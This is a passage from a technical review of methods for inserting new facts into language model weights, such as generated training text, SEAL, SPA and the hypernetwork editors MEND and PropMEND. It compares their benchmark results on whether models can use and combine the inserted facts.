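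| A very long list of implications | 45.0% | 52.1% |
| Several rewrites of the passage | 49.4% | 55.6% |
| Questions and answers | 37.3% | 48.7% |

Adding the word "long" to the prompt improved accuracy more than two rounds of reinforcement learning did. Before reinforcement learning, asking for rewrites worked about as well as asking for a long list, and afterward it worked better than any other prompt. Reinforcement learning still helped with every prompt, so it seems to do more than make the text longer.

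Rewording had little effect in *New News* but worked best here. The most likely reason is that the *New News* questions often ask about consequences, while SQuAD questions ask for what the passage already contains. Extra wordings make a stated fact easier to recall, but they don't add loss terms for its consequences.

Results also differ for questions and answers, which were the best kind of training text for Park and colleagues but the worst for Zweiger and colleagues before reinforcement learning. Quantity could explain much of the difference, because Park and colleagues trained on 1,024 conversations per news item, while Zweiger and colleagues used one generated text per passage.

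### More text from fixed prompts

Tang and colleagues tested whether a learned writer is still useful when the developer can generate much more text. Their method, SPA, uses seven fixed prompts, which ask for key concepts, a mind map, implications, questions that need critical thinking, case studies, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation.

A repeat of SEAL's 200-passage test used up to 3,200 generated texts per passage, all written by Qwen2.5-7B. At that maximum, a passage of roughly 150 tokens had about 600,000 tokens of training text.

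| Method, with 120 million training tokens | Accuracy on SQuAD |
|---|---|
| Before training | 31.3% |
| SEAL | 74.2% |
| Rewrites only | 86.9% |
| Questions and answers only | 89.6% |
| SPA | 91.3% |
| Passage in the prompt, no training | 91.4% |

SEAL did better than SPA with only a few texts per passage, but SPA overtook it at around 27 texts. Tang and colleagues' scores aren't directly comparable with those from Zweiger and colleagues. For training on five texts per passage, Tang and colleagues report 58.2%, whereas Zweiger and colleagues reported 43.8% for SEAL.

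SEAL probably falls behind because its texts become repetitive. Tang and colleagues measured repetition by running each method's output through a file-compression program, since repeated phrases compress well. SEAL's text shrank by a factor of 19.2, compared with 5.1 for simple rewrites and 4.4 for SPA. This follows from the reward, which depends on how well each text works by itself. Once the model finds a successful style, the reward doesn't encourage it to vary that style, even though a second copy of the same text teaches the model little.

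With 22 million tokens, the implications prompt was the most accurate of SPA's seven prompts when used alone, at 85.5%, while all seven together reached 87.7%. Implications and critical-thinking questions together reached 88.2%. But accuracy rose and fell irregularly as Tang and colleagues removed prompts, so a half-point difference is weak evidence that one set is better than another.

SPA nearly reached the in-context baseline, which is impressive for recall. But each passage had 600,000 tokens of training text and only about five test questions, so the training text probably contains most of those questions in some form. In that case, prompt coverage and entity-attached storage predict the same score.

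Tang and colleagues also used MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark whose questions draw on several news articles. With training text written by GPT-4o-mini, SPA raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 60.9% to 86.6% and Llama-3-8B's from 73.2% to 88.4%. This is better evidence that a model can combine facts from separate documents. But the high scores before training suggest that the models could guess many answers or already knew them, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from combining new facts.

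On QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about documents of around 5,000 tokens, SPA raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 39.3% to only 57.0%. The training text was about 350 times as long as the original documents, compared with 4,000 times for SQuAD, and this could explain part of the difference between the two results. Questions about long documents may also depend on how multiple details fit together, which a model could fail to learn even if it learned each detail.

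### One passage after another

SPA trains on all its passages together, but new facts usually arrive over time. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, studied a stream of 100 SQuAD passages, using implications written in advance by a model trained with SEAL. Their method, SCoL, leaves this text unchanged and trains the model to choose up to ten of its 28 layers to update for each passage. The reward increases when the model answers questions about the current passage and decreases when it forgets earlier ones.

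| Method | Accuracy right after each passage | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| Training on all 100 passages together | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| SEAL, one passage after another | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| SCoL without the penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |

SCoL forgot much less than SEAL, but its final accuracy on earlier passages was still about 8 points lower than before any training. Updating the last ten layers every time gave almost the same final accuracy, 20.1%, so most of the improvement in retention doesn't require a learned choice of layers. The learned choice helped more with accuracy right after each passage, which was 28.8% with the fixed layers.

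Another surprising result is that joint training did worse than no training. Wang and colleagues compare this to the reversal curse, because the model was trained on statements but tested with questions. But Zweiger and colleagues also trained on statements and tested with questions, and joint training on 200 passages with SEAL's implications raised their model's accuracy from 32.7% to 43.8%. So the difference between statements and questions can't cause the failure by itself. The training settings, the amount of text per passage, or using a model already tuned to follow instructions may have contributed.

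### Does the model need to write its own text?

A model should learn text in its own style more easily, because it already gives most of the words a high probability and training has less to change. But text from a stronger model may contain better inferences. In Zweiger and colleagues' experiments, training on GPT-4.1's implications worked better than training on the untrained writer's for single passages, but slightly worse for 200 passages together.

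*Cortex* (2026) reports a much larger advantage for the model's own text. The method inserts facts into GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, by distillation on answers to a fixed set of questions. When the researchers replaced the model's own answers with ones from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate of the edits fell from 89.5% to 21.4%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 75.8% to 15.9%.

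Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so the outside answers seem to have damaged the model's ability to respond properly. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether those answers contained worse information, but it shows that a more capable writer can produce much worse training text for a particular model.

### Errors in the generated text

When a model writes a false implication, training inserts the falsehood along with the original fact. False implications were already common among the short statements that DCT generates. Longer texts give the model more chances to make mistakes, and Park and colleagues' samples contain several kinds of error.

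Some of the model's samples alter the news item they are based on. Given an item about Canada winning the 2026 World Cup, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote that Canada had joined the nations that had previously hosted the tournament, confusing winning with hosting. A 14-billion-parameter model was given an item saying that astronomers had identified a brown dwarf called Renovatio Proxima as the closest star to Earth. It called the object the closest brown dwarf and added that it was not a conventional star. The model's existing beliefs about brown dwarfs seem to have weakened the claim the developer wanted to insert.

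Other samples refer to text that will be missing during training. One generated question was about the weight of the Feathered Goliath, a newly discovered bird. The model answered that the news included the bird's height but not its weight. When the developer removes the news and trains on this answer, the model learns to refer to a source that no user has provided.

The implications also contain a lot of filler. For a new mathematical operation called the sumgit transform, a model wrote paragraphs about possible uses in finance, epidemiology and network analysis without calculating anything. Self-QA samples about mathematics are more specific. One uses the definition of another new operation to work out which values it can produce. This may partly explain why Self-QA did better than implications on these questions.

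Neither Self-QA nor SEAL checks whether the text the model generates is true. SEAL's reward penalises an error only if it makes the model answer one of the passage's questions incorrectly. Text that leads the model to answer all five questions correctly can still earn the maximum reward if it also contains a made-up fact.

Tang and colleagues instead tell the model to keep strictly to the passage. This should reduce invented details, but it also discourages the model from using what it already knows. The won isn't in a passage about Velling's birth in Seoul, so a model that followed the instruction closely would leave it out. The instruction suits SQuAD better than propagation, because SQuAD's passages contain every answer.

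### The limit set by inference in context

A model can write a correct implication only if it can infer that implication with the passage in its prompt. If it doesn't know that Seoul is in South Korea, generating more text about Velling won't help it find the right currency. For example, Park and colleagues' smallest models often failed with the news in their prompts, and they didn't catch up even when Self-QA training used as much computation for them as for the 14-billion-parameter model.

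Park and colleagues trained each of their six models on Self-QA text written by each of the six. Training succeeded only when both the writer and the learner were capable enough, so better text from a strong writer couldn't make up for a weak learner. But a strong learner could outperform the weaker model whose text it trained on, probably because it already had the knowledge to use imperfect examples well.

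Lampinen and colleagues added inferences that a model had drawn in context to its fine-tuning data. Zweiger and colleagues cite this work as showing that such training can outperform in-context learning, so the in-context baseline isn't always the upper limit. This is possible because the model can use more computation to write the training text than to answer a test question. It can consider a few facts at a time and write out several steps, and the trained model can then start from the result.

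Developers can also give the model that writes the training text more than the passage, such as the correct answer, which Shenfeld and colleagues put in their teacher's prompt. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026) examines a possible drawback of this extra help when a model learns new rules. It compares training answers written with and without access to a worked solution, and examines whether that access changes how well the trained model applies several rules in sequence, even if its accuracy on practice questions stays about the same.

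## Can the weight update itself be trained to propagate a fact?

The methods so far change the text a model trains on or the probabilities it has to match, then use ordinary gradient descent to update the weights. A developer can instead keep the fact as a single sentence and change how the update is computed. This requires a hypernetwork, trained in advance on thousands of other facts, that converts the gradient from one sentence into a weight change that also supports the sentence's consequences. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) built such a system, *PropMEND*, by extending the weight editor MEND.

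### How MEND transforms a gradient

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each weight to lower the loss fastest. MEND passes the gradient through a hypernetwork before applying it.

A weight matrix is too large for another network to process directly. One with 8,000 rows and 2,000 columns has 16 million entries. But the gradient from a single token has a simple form:

∇_W L = δ uᵀ

Here u is the vector that enters the matrix W, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that comes out. Multiplying every entry of δ by every entry of u gives the whole matrix, so the hypernetwork needs only these two vectors, or 10,000 numbers in this example. It outputs altered versions of both, and the new weights are:

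W̃ = W − α δ̃ ũᵀ

The step size α is also learned. For a longer text, the contributions of the tokens add up.

Training the hypernetwork involves two nested steps. The inner step takes a question x with a new answer y and computes the loss of the original model:

L_inner = −log p_W(y | x)

The hypernetwork transforms the gradient of this loss, which gives the edited weights W̃. The outer step then scores the edited model:

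L_outer = −c · log p_W̃(y | x′) + KL( p_W(· | x_loc) ‖ p_W̃(· | x_loc) )

The first term is small if the edited model gives the new answer to a paraphrase x′. The second is small if the model's predictions on an unrelated question x_loc haven't changed. The constant c, typically 0.1, balances the two. Gradient descent on the outer loss adjusts the hypernetwork and the step sizes but doesn't change the original model. Researchers call this meta-training because it trains the procedure that later updates the model. A developer can then insert a fact by running only the inner step.

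### Putting the consequences in the outer loss

MEND's outer loss rewards an update for making paraphrases work, but not for making the currency question answerable. PropMEND replaces the paraphrase with P propagation questions qᵢ and their answers aᵢ, so the first term of the outer loss becomes c times:

L_e = −(1/P) Σᵢ log p_W̃(aᵢ | qᵢ)

The inner loss becomes the ordinary next-token loss on the fact f, so the method accepts any text and not only question-answer pairs:

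L_inner = −log p_W(f)

Suppose a meta-training example concerns an invented woman born in Kenya. The inner step uses only the sentence about her birth. The outer step prompts the edited model for the capital of her country of birth and adjusts the hypernetwork to make "Nairobi" more probable. Once the hypernetwork is trained, the developer can give it the sentence about Velling without writing any questions or implications about her.

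DCT and SPA have to generate text for every new fact, whereas PropMEND does most of its computation beforehand, in meta-training that typically took about ten hours. Inserting 50 facts into Qwen2.5-1.5B and testing them then took 102 seconds longer than testing the unedited model, while ordinary training of all the weights added 1,442 seconds.

The change to the outer loss accounts for almost all of the improvement. Liu and colleagues tested this on a smaller variant that updates five of Qwen's 28 layers. With propagation questions in the outer loss, it correctly answered 56.7% of questions about the consequences of new facts. With paraphrases instead, it answered 10.6%, barely above the unedited model's 8.0%. The choice of layers also matters, since updating the five layers nearest the output gave 41.2%. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026)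 argues that different multi-hop questions need the fact at different depths, which may explain the difference.

### Answers that already appear in the fact

Liu and colleagues first tested PropMEND on RippleEdits, the benchmark that ChainEdit used. They found that many of its questions don't require much propagation. For example, one edit makes Nicholas Carminowe, a medieval politician, a sibling of the musician Prince. When a model is then asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, Prince's label, "Nicholas Carminowe" counts as correct, so the model could get this right by repeating the name from the edit. A question about the professions of Prince's siblings is harder, because the answer, "Member of Parliament", doesn't appear in the inserted sentence.

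Of the 2,959 test questions that measure whether an edit took effect, 1,373 have an answer that appears verbatim in the inserted fact. The table shows these separately from the rest, along with a third group of questions whose answers the edit shouldn't change. The edited model is Llama-3.2-1B, and another language model judged its answers.

| Method | Answer in the fact | Answer not in the fact | Unaffected questions |
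|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 11.6% | 9.2% | 27.7% |
| Continued pretraining, all weights | 76.0% | 7.8% | 16.0% |
| MEMIT | 17.0% | 12.7% | 24.5% |
| MEND, meta-trained on the same edits | 63.5% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% | 35.4% |
| Fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% | 28.7% |

Continued pretraining, which here means ordinary next-token training on the inserted sentence, did as well as PropMEND when the answer was in the sentence but slightly worse than no training when it wasn't. Averaged over both groups of questions, it would score about 39%, up from about 10% before the edit, but all of that improvement comes from answers the model could copy from the fact.

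This also affects how to read ChainEdit's results. ChainEdit improved most on the benchmark's logical generalization questions, and 55% of those questions in Liu and colleagues' test set have an answer that appears in the edit.

PropMEND's 22.4% equals the in-context baseline, but that baseline is low. Many RippleEdits questions are about obscure people, so a small model often lacks the other fact needed to answer them.

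The last column raises another problem, because PropMEND improved answers to unaffected questions by almost 8 points and the inserted facts can't have supplied those answers. Liu and colleagues split the benchmark's edits at random, and the same subjects often recur. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* reports that 600 of the 839 edits in the Popular subset concern a subject that appears more than once. The hypernetwork may therefore have learned some answers about people in the test set during meta-training, which could also explain part of PropMEND's 13-point gain on answers that aren't in the fact.

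### A test with unseen entities and relations

Liu and colleagues built a second dataset, Controlled RippleEdit, to control what the model already knows and what meta-training has covered. Each item is a short story that connects an invented person or company to three real entities of the same kind. In one, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The questions ask about one of these countries but identify it only through Jacobson, for example by asking for the currency of the country where he was born.

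The dataset uses 189 well-known entities, including countries, languages, animals and historical events, and 38 relations such as "capital of". Before any edits, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 direct questions about such entities. The model then answered 87% to 91% of direct questions correctly, so missing background knowledge can't explain most failures.

The hypernetwork was meta-trained on 4,000 stories. All four tests use new stories but differ in whether the real entities and the relations appeared in meta-training.

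| Method | Both seen | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 8.0% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Continued pretraining, all weights | 12.0% | 9.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| MEMIT | 16.0% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 9.6% |
| PropMEND | 64.0% | 34.7% | 33.3% | 17.7% |
| PropMEND, larger and with more data | 98.5% | 42.2% | 42.9% | 17.8% |
| Story in the prompt | 63.1% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 51.9% |

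PropMEND matched the in-context baseline, which puts the story in the prompt, when meta-training had covered both the entities and the relations. It achieved 53% of the baseline's improvement with new entities, 47% with new relations, and only 20% with both new, though that was still better than any other method that changed the weights.

Liu and colleagues then increased the meta-training data to 30,000 stories and the hypernetwork from 163 million to 3.4 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the model it edits. Accuracy on familiar combinations became almost perfect, but it rose by only 0.1 points when both the entity and the relation were new. Llama-3.2-1B showed a similar pattern, with 97.8% accuracy on familiar combinations and 20.9% when both were new.

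The edits also damaged some existing knowledge. After PropMEND inserted a story into Llama-3.2-1B, the model's accuracy on direct questions fell from 94.3% to 81.6% for entities that meta-training had not covered. For entities it had covered, accuracy rose slightly if the relation was also covered, but fell from 94.2% to 84.0% if the relation was new. In a preliminary test, PropMEND also tended to make long answers worse.

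### Propagation tied to familiar relations

PropMEND suggests a possibility between entity-attached storage and prompt coverage, in which propagation works for any new fact but only along the relations that meta-training covered. For example, a hypernetwork might learn to turn a sentence linking a person to a country into a weight update that lets the model use the country's currency, capital and dialling code to answer questions about the person. This would work for Velling and for any other new person. But if no meta-training question asked about religion, the update might not help with the most common religion in her country of birth.

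This weakens the dialling code test from the first section, which relies on training never having involved telephones. Controlled RippleEdit includes dialling codes among the relations used in meta-training, so a correct answer from PropMEND could reflect practice on other people's dialling codes. A fair test also has to leave the relation out of meta-training, as the dataset does for a country's largest religion.

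However, the results fit this explanation only in part. PropMEND's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 34.7% when the relations were familiar but the entities were new, and the larger hypernetwork reached only 42.2%. Rules that apply to any entity should have worked well here, so much of what PropMEND learned seems to depend on particular entities too.

One explanation is that the hypernetwork memorised the answers. The entities and relations used in meta-training form only about 690 combinations, such as South Korea and its currency, and a network with 163 million parameters could store the answers to all of them. When a story mentions South Korea, the hypernetwork could then write "won", "Seoul" and "+82" into the update, and the edited model would not have to combine any facts.

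The larger hypernetwork's scores support this. It beat the in-context baseline by 35 points on familiar combinations but remained 17 points below it on new entities. If the gain had come from making the model better at combining facts in general, it should also have helped with new entities, since the model knew nearly as much about them.

Memorisation can't explain everything, because PropMEND still gained 28 points on new entities with familiar relations. One possible explanation, which Liu and colleagues didn't test, involves the input vectors u. When a model processes the words "South Korea", its internal vectors probably contain some information about the country, much as Geva and colleagues found for the subjects of sentences. A hypernetwork could learn to make some of this information available when the model processes Velling's name, and the same operation would work for other countries.

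Some of the held-out items also closely resemble ones used in meta-training. The new animals include the giant panda, although "panda" was in the training set. One new relation is the script of a language, and one training relation is a language's writing system. The scores for new entities and new relations may therefore be somewhat inflated. The 30,000 stories in the larger experiment were more examples of the original kind, so it is still unclear whether meta-training on hundreds of relations would help with unfamiliar ones.

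### Planning an edit together with its neighbours

*Revisiting Ripple Effects* takes the opposite approach and lists the affected facts at the time of the edit. Its method, joint neighbourhood optimisation (JNO), starts with one list of facts to change and another of facts to keep. If the American president changes from Biden to Trump, the first lady should change too, but the capital and currency should not. JNO then plans all the changes together before it updates the weights.

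Like ROME, JNO treats a layer as a lookup table. Each fact i has a key kᵢ, which is the vector entering the layer's weight matrix W, and a planned value vᵢ, which is the vector that should come out. JNO chooses the values by minimising:

L = −Σᵢ log P(oᵢ* | vᵢ) + α Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ) ‖vᵢ − W kᵢ‖² + β Σᵢ<ⱼ sᵢⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first term makes each value produce the right new answer oᵢ*. The second penalises large changes, and the penalty grows with dᵢ, which measures how closely the fact's key resembles that of a fact the edit should preserve. The third keeps two values close together if their keys are close, and sᵢⱼ is largest for the most similar keys. A single matrix needs a large update to turn two nearly identical inputs into very different outputs, and that update may damage other facts.

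JNO also cancels an edit if its planned values don't make the right answers probable enough. On Llama-3-8B, it cancelled 31 of 839 edits, and the results still include those 31.

A control experiment separates the effect of the listed facts from the effect of the joint plan. All three versions use the same MEMIT-style procedure to update the weights.

| What the editor inserts | Logical generalization | Chained questions | Unaffected facts about the subject |
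|---|---|---|---|
| The edit alone | 58.5% | 39.1% | 43.8% |
| The edit and all its neighbours, without a joint plan | 61.6% | 43.9% | 46.5% |
| The same facts, planned jointly | 69.7% | 55.8% | 69.2% |

Adding the neighbouring facts raised the score by a few points, and planning them jointly raised it much more. So how an editor combines the facts can matter as much as which facts it receives. The starting score of 58.5% is far above the 18.6% that Dong and colleagues reported for MEMIT on logical generalization, so the two studies' tests probably differ too much to compare their scores directly.

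JNO still depends on its list of facts. The researchers point out that two weight updates can agree on every listed fact and differ on an unlisted one, so success on the list doesn't guarantee success on other facts. Adding facts two steps away from the edit raised the scores for logical generalization and chained questions by only about half a point. The experiments don't include PropMEND, so they don't show whether a planned list works better than a learned update.

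### Generating the update from a document

Several hypernetworks from 2026 generate a weight update directly from text, without computing a gradient. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), the base model processes a document, and a hypernetwork converts the resulting internal vectors into LoRA matrices for the same model. Its training is based on context distillation, as *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) explains, so one pass through the hypernetwork replaces separate distillation for each document. Another system, SHINE, adds learned memory tokens to the document and generates the update from the model's internal vectors at those tokens.

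An update that is produced quickly may not propagate the document's facts. Whether it does probably depends, as with PropMEND, on the questions or texts used to train the hypernetwork. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a hypernetwork on sets of facts in which exactly one is relevant to each question. This teaches it to find the right fact among distractors, but not to combine two inserted facts.

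*Internalizer* (2026) applies the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, but trains the hypernetwork to make the model reproduce documents. Without the document in the prompt, the edited model's top prediction for the next token was right 84.9% of the time when it had the correct preceding text, about 22 percentage points better than the base model. The score measures recall of the wording, and the researchers leave tests on practical tasks for later.

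Inserting many facts is another unsolved problem for learned updates. Liu and colleagues tested PropMEND on one edit at a time, and its predecessor, MEND, fails quickly when edits accumulate. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), MEND's success rate on GPT-J fell to 2.4% after 50 consecutive edits and to zero by 1,000. A filter called REVIVE, which removes the parts of each update that would disturb the strongest directions in the original weights, kept the success rate at 81.2% after 1,000 edits. The experiment shows that the model can still recall the inserted facts, but doesn't test whether it can infer their consequences.

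Updates that a hypernetwork generates from different documents may also interfere with one another. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that these updates were much more alike than those from ordinary fine-tuning, which pointed in almost unrelated directions. Part of each generated update may therefore be a general change in how the model answers, which could make it harder to add several together without losing what is specific to each document. They got better results by merging the hypernetwork's internal vectors and generating one update from the result than by combining the finished updates.

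## Is it the consequences or the varied wording that helps?

Text that spells out a fact's consequences is also more varied than the fact repeated word for word, so either property could explain why training on it helps. Suppose a developer trains one model on "Mara Velling was born in Seoul" a hundred times and another on a hundred generated sentences about her nationality, her first language and her country's currency, and the second model answers more questions about her correctly. It may have learned the inferences in those sentences, or seeing her name in more varied contexts may have made her birthplace easier to retrieve.

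Most methods that rely on generated text mix consequences with varied wording. Self-QA, the best of the protocols that Park and colleagues compared, produces both new wordings and new inferences. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), the model chooses its own study strategies for each document, including paraphrases, questions and answers, and concept maps. These mixtures may work well, but their scores don't show which of the two helped.

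One control is to train a model on text that is equally varied but contains no consequences. For Velling, the text would include sentences like "Seoul is Mara Velling's birthplace" and questions like "Which city was she born in?", but nothing about South Korea or the won. If this model answers the currency question as well as one trained on consequences, the consequences weren't necessary.

### Stating a fact without using it

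O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) ran a control of this kind in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They wrote invented facts into Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Most of the facts conflict with what the models already know, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. Each fact comes with five types of question, none of which appear in training.

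| Type | Question about Zorvathine | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is its phase behaviour? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How could someone turn it from solid to liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Would a vessel made of it stay solid if it held liquid nitrogen? | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | How does its response to cooling differ from an ordinary metal's? | It would melt |

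O'Neill and colleagues grade every answer in two ways. Strict grading requires the conclusion that answers the question. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that states the fact without resolving the question. If a model responds to the question about liquid nitrogen by stating that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, the answer passes only lenient grading. The accuracy gap is lenient accuracy minus strict accuracy, and a large gap indicates that the model can state the fact but doesn't use it.

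They compared training text that repeats the same statement in two fixed formats with text that gives 24 varied examples per fact. The varied examples include rewordings, questions with answers, a consequence in an everyday scenario, and a contrast with the common belief that the fact contradicts. After a model had learned one fact, the gap was 26 to 28 points with repeated statements and 3 to 4 points with varied examples. This held for both model sizes with LoRA, and for the smaller model when training updated all its weights.

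The varied examples include a consequence, so this comparison can't separate the effect of consequences from the effect of varied wording. To separate them, O'Neill and colleagues trained the smaller model on 24 different prompts that only asked for the fact or restated it. The gap fell from 27.4 points to 5.4. Training on the repeated statement for 192 steps instead of 24 did not consistently improve results on the application, composition and counterfactual questions. Varied wording alone therefore seems to remove most of the gap.

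But a smaller gap isn't always an improvement. If a model's lenient accuracy fell from 80% to 56% while its strict accuracy stayed at 52%, the gap would shrink from 28 points to 4, but the model would use the fact no better than before. In the main comparison, strict accuracy on the three harder question types was higher with varied examples, so the smaller gap there reflects better answers. For the control with 24 restatements, O'Neill and colleagues report only the gap.

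It's also unclear what the varied wording teaches. Under repeated training, the right response is always the same sentence, so the model may learn to recite it whenever a question mentions Zorvathine. Only lenient grading rewards this habit. Twenty-four different prompts with different answers would teach the model to answer the specific question. On this explanation, the model could already work out what happens to the vessel, and varied wording only stopped it from reciting the sentence instead. This would still count as propagation, because the model gives the right answer, but it would be weak evidence about how the model stores the fact.

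### Twenty facts in a row

O'Neill and colleagues also wrote twenty facts into Qwen3-4B, merging each update into the weights before starting the next. They then tested the first nineteen with strict grading, leaving out the counterfactual questions.

| Training method | Accuracy on the first 19 facts |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on repeated statements | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 27% |
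| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on varied examples | 46% |

With a second set of invented facts, accuracy was 2.9% after repeated statements and 36.8% after varied examples, so the difference doesn't depend on one choice of facts.

All three distillation methods used the prompts from the varied examples and put the fact in the teacher's prompt. They may have done worse than fine-tuning because their targets were worse. Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, wrote the answers for fine-tuning, while the distillation teacher was Qwen3-4B itself, with all previous updates applied. Reverse KL did slightly better than forward KL here, although Tang and Yang found it much worse at teaching new facts. The two results are compatible because this test measures how much survives later training, and a loss that changes the student less may also overwrite less.

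Another experiment by O'Neill and colleagues counts against a natural interpretation of the table, that varied examples store each fact more robustly. They wrote one original fact into the model, followed by the same ten later facts, and varied the training text for the original and the later facts separately. The table shows final accuracy on the original fact, averaged over 24 such facts and three runs.

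| | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Original fact repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Original fact varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Switching the later facts to varied examples raised accuracy by 37.6 points on average, while switching the original fact made no clear difference. This suggests that varied wording doesn't attach a fact more firmly to its entity, since a more firmly attached fact should better survive the same later training. Varied examples seem to do less damage to what the model learned earlier.

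The wrong answers fit the idea of a recitation habit. Among facts trained with repeated statements, the model failed every question at the end of the sequence in 54 cases. In these cases, 68.8% of its wrong answers gave content from a fact it had learned later. Yet in the median failed case, the sentence stating the original fact kept 69% of the increase in probability from training. The model had apparently kept some trace of the fact, but questions about it now triggered a different one. This evidence is indirect because it rests on the probability of a single sentence per fact, and O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that anyone could recover the lost answers.

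The researchers note that repeating one sentence for 24 steps changes the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples do, and that larger changes cause more forgetting. The difference between 1% and 46% may therefore come partly from the size of the updates, but they didn't compare updates of equal size. They also tried forcing each new LoRA update to use different directions from the earlier ones, which left accuracy on application and composition questions about the same (46.7%, compared with 44.4% without the constraint).

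The other limitation is that the training damages the model more generally. After the model was trained on twenty facts with varied examples, its average score on a small set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Its ability to use a new fact placed in its prompt fell less, from 83.3% to 73.9%. Some of the apparent forgetting could therefore be a loss of general ability, even with the better kind of training text.

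### Facts memorised under a meaningless token

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, separate a fact from its wording more completely. They invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as a person's mother or a book's author, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in two phases. In the first, a new, meaningless token replaces the relation, so the model memorises strings like "Angela Becker [X] Lisa Medina". In the second, the model trains on an ordinary prompt, such as a question about who someone's mother is, for only some of the facts. The test uses facts left out of the second phase and wordings that appeared in neither.

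After the first phase, the model answered 36% of ordinary prompts correctly. One pass over 50 facts per relation, all with the same prompt wording, raised this to 76%. For facts about authors, eight passes over a single fact with a single prompt reached about the same level. But the first phase had to be thorough. With three passes of memorisation instead of twenty, accuracy on author questions with new wordings dropped from 98% to 35%.

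In Velling's case, the model would memorise "Mara Velling [X] Seoul" and then learn from questions about other people that [X] means "was born in". It could then answer "Where was Mara Velling born?" even though it was never trained on an ordinary sentence about her.

This rules out the narrowest version of the prompt coverage hypothesis, in which every fact needs its own training on every form of question. A model can learn a question form from some facts and apply it to others that it memorised in the same way. A broader version could still be true, in which the model needs training on each question form for each relation, but not for each fact. This transfer also makes testing harder, because a developer would have to leave a question form out of the training text about everyone, not just Velling.

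The model may not have learned the meaning of each relation as well as these scores imply. Each invented subject seems to have had only one memorised fact, so a model could often succeed by giving the one answer it associates with the name. Wu and colleagues checked for this with prompts that follow the name with unrelated small talk about the weather or the weekend. The memorised answer appeared in 3% of the model's responses to these prompts after the first phase and in 26% after the second. A harder test would be to ask the model where Angela Becker went to school and check that it doesn't answer with her mother's name.

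However, an indiscriminate link between two names can't be the whole explanation. When Wu and colleagues left out the meaningless token and had the model memorise only pairs of names, training it on ordinary prompts for half of the facts didn't improve its answers to newly worded prompts about the other half. The token seems to give the model something it can later connect to the words for the relation.

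Ordinary fine-tuning in the same study provides a simpler test of varied wording. With one wording per fact, accuracy on new wordings never rose above 55%, even with more passes. With ten wordings per fact, it reached 91% after a single pass. The training texts contained no consequences, so varied wording was enough for the model to recognise new ways of asking for a stated fact.

It was less useful for inference. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 1% of reversed questions about mothers and children. After rote memorisation and training on reversed questions for half of the pairs, it correctly answered 26% of those about the other half. With the fact in its prompt, it answered all of them correctly.

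For two-hop questions, the model learned who someone's child was and where that child had studied, and had to combine the two facts. Accuracy was 14% without rote memorisation of the first fact, 36% after twenty passes of rote memorisation, and 95% with both facts in the prompt. Five, ten or fifteen passes brought no improvement. When the model chose from a list of answers instead of writing its own, accuracy was 16% after both fifteen and twenty passes, so the jump to 36% may be partly due to how the model worded its answers.

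Wu and colleagues also translated the prompts into German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. The model could still recall the facts when the names stayed the same, but not when the names were translated too. The memorised facts therefore seem to depend on the written form of the name. For an invented person, this is a weak test of whether facts are attached to the entity, because the model has no other knowledge linking the two spellings to the same person.

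### Rewording news articles

Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, tested varied wording on real documents. They trained Llama-2-7B on 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024, all published after its original training data ends, and asked it 468 questions about them. One method used a single prompt to generate up to 40 paraphrases of each article. Another used four prompts, which asked for a version simple enough for a toddler, a Wikipedia-style version, a version in terse and difficult language, and a set of questions and answers.

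Training on the original articles alone helped only modestly. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases, and training on text generated with all four prompts brought it within a few points of the model's score when given the right article in context. Abonizio and colleagues conclude that several prompts produce more useful variety than one. But when they removed the questions and answers, the three remaining styles together did about as well as ordinary paraphrases, and questions and answers alone did better than those three styles. The extra benefit therefore seems to come from the question format rather than from a wider range of styles.

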